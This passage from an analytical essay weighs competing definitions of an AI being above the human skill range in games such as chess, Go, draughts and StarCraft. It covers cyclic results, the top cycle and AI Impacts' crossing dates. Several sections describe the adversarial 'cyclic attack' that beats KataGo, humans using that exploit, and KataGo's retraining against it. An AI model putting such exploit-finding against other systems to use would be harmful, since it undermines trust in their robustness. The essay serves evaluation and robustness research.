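By the third definition, the AI is not above the range either, because it wins only 20% of its games against someone who has studied it. The second and third definitions agree here only because the specialist has already studied the AI. If the AI had won 97% of its games against this person a year earlier, it would have been above the range by the second definition. It would still not have been above the range by the third, provided a year of study was allowed, but no result could have shown this yet.

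If everyone is ranked by their worst result, the order depends on which opponents count. With all opponents included, the specialist's worst result is 30%, the AI's is 20% and the expert's is 5%, against the AI. If only human opponents count, the expert's worst result is 70%, and the expert moves from third place to first.

The profile avoids these problems and still allows some comparisons. If we count a player's result against itself as 50%, the AI, the expert and the specialist each do better than the novice against all four opponents. We can't rank any two of those three this way, because each does better than the other against at least one opponent. Unlike the averages, the profile also shows that the AI does hardly better than the novice against the specialist, winning 20% of the time compared with the novice's 15%.

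Nash averaging, which computes the opponents' weights from the table, ties the AI, the expert and the specialist for first place. Their weights, calculated from win probability minus one half, are about 0.21, 0.32 and 0.47. Each player's weight is proportional to the margin between the other two, and the specialist's is largest because the AI beats the expert by the largest margin.

### The top cycle

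The top cycle, which voting theorists call the Smith set, is the smallest group whose members all usually beat everyone outside it. If one player usually beats everybody, that player is the whole group. When there are no exact ties, we can find it as follows:

1. Start with a player who usually beats at least as many others as anyone else does.
2. Add everyone who usually beats a member of the group.
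3. Repeat the second step until there is nobody left to add.

In the invented table, the AI, the expert and the specialist each beat two opponents, so we can start with any of them. Starting with the AI, we add the specialist, who beats it, and then the expert, who beats the specialist. The novice beats nobody and is left out. The top cycle therefore contains the AI and two of the three humans. Because two humans share the top cycle with it, the AI isn't above the human range. It has no definite place inside the range either, though it is above the novice.

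Extra copies of the specialist would join the top cycle without removing anyone from it. But the method considers only which player wins more often, not by how much, so a small change in a win rate near 50% can alter the group completely. The AI would be the only member if it beat the specialist 51% of the time, as would the specialist if it beat the expert 51% of the time.

Balduzzi and colleagues want an evaluation method to be unaffected by redundant copies, to change little when the data change little, and to agree with intuition in simple cases. The interval of ratings fails the first test. The head-to-head order and the top cycle pass it but fail the second. A profile by type of opponent passes both but does not rank the players.

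The choice of pool matters too. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a program trained to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacker lures KataGo into losing a large ring of stones. The paper's term for this, "cyclic attack", refers to the ring, not to cyclic skill. KataGo beats professionals, and the attacker wins most of its games against KataGo but loses to most amateurs. *Human games*, a page from the same project, reports that a team member who was a novice at Go beat the attacker convincingly. The attacker was at a disadvantage in that test because it planned its moves as if its opponent were KataGo with almost no search.

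Suppose we put KataGo, a professional, that novice and the attacking program in one pool. KataGo beats the professional, the professional beats the novice, the novice beats the attacker and the attacker beats KataGo. Bertrand and colleagues call a table fully cyclic when a single cycle runs through all its players. This table is fully cyclic, so its top cycle includes even the novice. We should therefore leave attacking programs out of the pool when asking about a human range, and count their methods only after people can use them.

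Suppose the pool contains only people and one AI, the people have a clear order among themselves, and the AI beats the best of them. If nobody beats the AI, the top cycle is the AI alone. Otherwise, the top cycle consists of the AI, the weakest person who usually beats it, and everyone ranked above that person. The AI's position in the human order is therefore uncertain from the top down to that person.

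### When the definitions agree

If the table is additive, the player with the highest rating usually beats everyone else, so the ratings, the head-to-head order and the top cycle all give the same answer. The worst-case definition also gives this answer if the pool includes people who have studied the program as much as that definition allows.

Exact additivity isn't necessary. If we change one entry in the invented table so that the AI beats the specialist 80% of the time, the AI's average rises to 0.91, compared with 0.55 for the expert. The AI is then above the range by each of the first three definitions, although the cyclic component still makes up about 5% of the squared log-odds.

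In the original table that share is about 28%, but among the three people alone it is only 0.6%, and their Elo ratings predict every result between them to within two percentage points. The people form a nearly perfect range, but the AI has no place on it, and a test of human results alone would not have detected this.

When one player beats everyone, the definitions usually agree, but a rating can still differ if the margins are unusual. In the earlier table, A narrowly beats both of the others, yet Elo ranks B first. When an AI usually beats every human, the head-to-head results are better evidence than the rating that it is above the human range.

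### Real, blurred at the top, or an artefact

One position is that the human range is real enough for practical purposes, because cycles are small compared with the gap between a novice and a champion. *The range of human intelligence*, by the AI progress research group AI Impacts, gives human chess ratings of around 800 to 2800. For a gap of 2,000 points, the Elo formula predicts odds of 100,000 to 1 in the stronger player's favor, so a difference in style worth 50 or 100 points can't make a novice equal to a champion. AI Impacts also observes that chess programs took about forty years to improve from 1300 to 2800, and Go programs about twenty-five years to cover most of the human range.

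The slow climb is weaker evidence for a single line of skill than it looks, because an average over all players would also rise smoothly if a program overtook different kinds of players at different times. AI Impacts itself says there is no good global measure for comparing performance across different kinds of minds. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* provides better evidence for a single line, since one number per person predicted matches between humans best in all six games it tested.

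To extend this position to an AI, we would need results between that AI and many different people. The position would gain support if those results were close to additive, if leaving out any one person changed the AI's rating by no more than luck would explain, and if months of study gained people only a few dozen points. A wide range of human ratings is not enough, because it doesn't limit how far results against an AI can differ from what the ratings predict.

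A second position accepts the range but holds that its upper edge is blurred. The invented table fits this position, since everyone agrees about the novice and the uncertainty is all among the top three. In practice, the blur extends down to the weakest player who can learn to beat the program. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) reports that Kellin Pelrine, who used the attack to beat KataGo in 2022, is an amateur, so in Go the blur extends below the professionals.

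This position predicts that people near the top can learn to beat the AI while ordinary players can't, and that most cycles involve the AI or the strongest humans. Teaching the exploit to players of many ratings would test it directly. The blur would be narrow if only strong amateurs succeeded, but would cover most of the range if beginners did too.

The upper edge also moves over time. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) suggests that the highest human rating on record, 2882, would probably have been lower without chess programs to learn from. In The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), the Go professional Park Jung-sang similarly credits a decade of training with AI for human progress. A program that passed the best human Go players of 2016 would therefore face stronger ones today.

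The third position is that the range is an artefact of projecting many abilities onto one line. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) defend a view of this kind about general intelligence in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They consider a model that sorts all cognitive tasks into types, weights each type and combines the results into one score. They argue that any such model would be arbitrary, because a model with different weights would be about as plausible and give a very different score. They expect AI systems to combine superhuman insight with errors that few humans would make, even within a single domain.

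The argument is weaker for a game, because winning is the only measure and we don't have to weight spelling against vision. But we still have to weight the opponents. The AI in the invented table ranks first or third depending on how many specialists there are, and the rules of a game don't settle how many there should be.

The strongest evidence for this position would be that people themselves lack a stable order. Different reasonable pools would rank the same people differently, and a large cyclic component would remain in their results after many games per pair. The human data described earlier don't show this for chess, where ratings predict results well, although a single rating fits StarCraft less closely. The case is stronger for comparisons between humans and AI, and stronger still for general intelligence, where there is no agreed way to decide who won.

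Chilson and Schwitzgebel also argue that a system can make obvious mistakes and still have outstanding general intelligence. By the same reasoning, KataGo's losses to the exploit don't show that it is a mediocre Go player, though they do refute the claim that no human can beat it.

### How the definition changes a crossing date

If skill can be ranked on a single line, a program that goes from below the weakest human to above the strongest must pass everyone in between, and the crossing date is when it passes the strongest. If skill can't be ranked this way, each matchup has its own crossing date, and the program may never overtake some people. AI Impacts has published several studies of how long AI took to cross the human range in particular games, and they don't all define the crossing the same way.

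The chess study uses an interval of ratings, from about 800 for a beginner to 2882. It dates the crossing to 2006, when the program Rybka 1.2 had a rating of 2902 on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list. Garry Kasparov had the highest human rating at the time, 2851. The study doesn't use Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Kasparov, because winning that match doesn't imply a higher rating. Yet *Historic trends in chess AI*, also from AI Impacts, dates superhuman chess AI to that match, nine years earlier than the chess study does.

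The 2006 date also depends on how the two rating scales were linked. The Swedish association rates programs by having them play each other, so the comparison with Kasparov relies on the offset between program and human ratings. Rybka was 51 points ahead of him, about the standard error of an offset based on fifty games between evenly matched players. The top program's rating then rose to 3558 by July 2020, or about 47 points a year. At that pace, an error of 100 points in the offset would move the crossing date by about two years.

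For draughts, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) uses direct success against people instead. It uses the date 1994, when the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, before he withdrew because of illness. Chinook won the title but never beat Tinsley, so the match shows only that it was about level with him, which isn't enough to meet the head-to-head definition.

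The worst-case date in draughts is unusually clear because researchers weakly solved the game in 2007, meaning they found a way to play from the starting position that guarantees at least a draw. Nobody can achieve a winning record against a program that plays this way, however much they study. But a human who also played perfectly would draw every game, so there might always be someone the program doesn't usually beat. AI Impacts notes that a program with this solution could still get better at beating weaker players.

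*Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) likewise compares players by their ability to beat each other. It dates the end of the human range to 2018, when AlphaStar beat the professional MaNa 5–0. MaNa had apparently finished 13th in that year's championship circuit, so the date is based on a match against one strong professional, not on results against the best ones. Korzekwa cautions that the match doesn't show AlphaStar was the stronger player in general, and that any comparison depends on how fast the program is allowed to give commands.

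The definition makes the largest difference in Go. Gleave and colleagues date superhuman play to March 2016, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, sets the range from 30 kyu, a beginner's rank, to at least the ninth professional dan, and dates the crossing to 2017. AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, in a three-game match that May. Three games are too few to prove that AlphaGo was better, so Grace also considers a version announced in October, which won 89 of 100 games against the May version. If the May version would have won more than 11% of its games against Ke Jie, the October version should win more than half of its games against him.

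The 11% is a safe assumption, because a program with only that chance in each game would win a three-game match about 3% of the time. The chain is the weak step because it treats 89 wins in 100 as a lead of about 363 points that carries over in full to games against a human, which is true only if log-odds add. Such a chain fails for Zen and the two AlphaGo versions that form a cycle in the earlier table. Grace's date is still reasonable for people who play their usual game, because AlphaGo had beaten Ke Jie directly and the chain only supplements that result.

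By the worst-case definition, Go has no established crossing date. Wang and colleagues report that human experts learned the attack and could consistently beat KataGo without a computer's help. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an essay by a Go player, draws the conclusion in its title. KataGo's developer has since trained it against the attack. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a retrained attacker still won 56% of its games against the May 2024 network, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. That attacker was a program, so the result doesn't show that a person could still do the same.

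In July 2026, the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone handicap. Some analysts had thought before the match that he might need as many as six stones. In *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* (Son), Shin says he chose two stones because people can't beat AI in an even game, while three would have given him the advantage. His claim about even games is plausible for ordinary play, but Pelrine's win shows that it isn't true of every style.

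The match gives only a rough measure of KataGo's lead over the best human at ordinary play. A player with a 30% chance of winning each game would win at least two out of three about 22% of the time. Shin said he couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones. Since he never played it on even terms, the match doesn't change the date of the crossing under any of the definitions.

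| Definition | When did Go programs pass the best humans? |
|---|---|
| Interval of ratings | 2016 or 2017, depending on which evidence is enough |
| Head-to-head order | Perhaps 2017, but KataGo no longer qualified once people had learned the attack |
| Worst case | Open |
| Profile | 2016 or 2017 against ordinary play, open against people who use an exploit |

The second row shows that a crossing may not be permanent. A program can beat every human one year but not the next because one person has learned to beat it, even though its average result against everyone else stays the same.

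### What a placement should report

No definition of the human range suits every purpose, so anyone who ranks an AI among humans should publish enough information for readers to apply their own definition. Six items cover most of what readers need.

- **The pool.** List the people and programs, how much each opponent counts, and the conditions of play. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* includes a game only if the human's rating and the handicap are known. It also warns that the hardware varied from two-core laptops at a 2014 event to 1,202 processors for AlphaGo in 2015. Time limits matter as well. In the match against Shin, KataGo had 20 seconds a move, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*.
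- **The number of games for each pair.** If an AI wins two of ten games against someone, an equally good player would do that badly about 5% of the time. If it wins four of twenty, the chance is about 0.6%, although the win rate is the same.
- **The size of the cyclic part.** Give it with and without the AI in the table, and state the scale and how perfect scores were handled. In the invented example, the human results alone would have given 0.6% instead of 28%. It should be compared with the amount that luck would produce from the same number of games.
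- **The worst known opponent.** Report who or what does best against the AI, its score, and how it does against everyone else. The attack on KataGo would be much less surprising if the attacking program also beat professionals. If nobody has looked for such an opponent, the report should say that too.
- **The access that opponent had.** Wang and colleagues' attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see the network's internal weights, and its training took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Shin studied KataGo for months, but he told reporters that one unexpected move early in the first game had made his last month of preparation useless. An opponent who has played two games against a program provides much weaker evidence that it is safe from exploits.
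- **The date, version and settings.** The original attacker won 95.7% of its games against a version of KataGo that searched 4,096 positions per move, and 72% against one that searched ten million. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo's developer began training it against the attack in December 2022, by starting about 0.1% of its practice games from positions where the attack was under way. The updated networks beat the original attacker, but further training produced one that beat them. A score from before such an update describes a different program from the one now in use.
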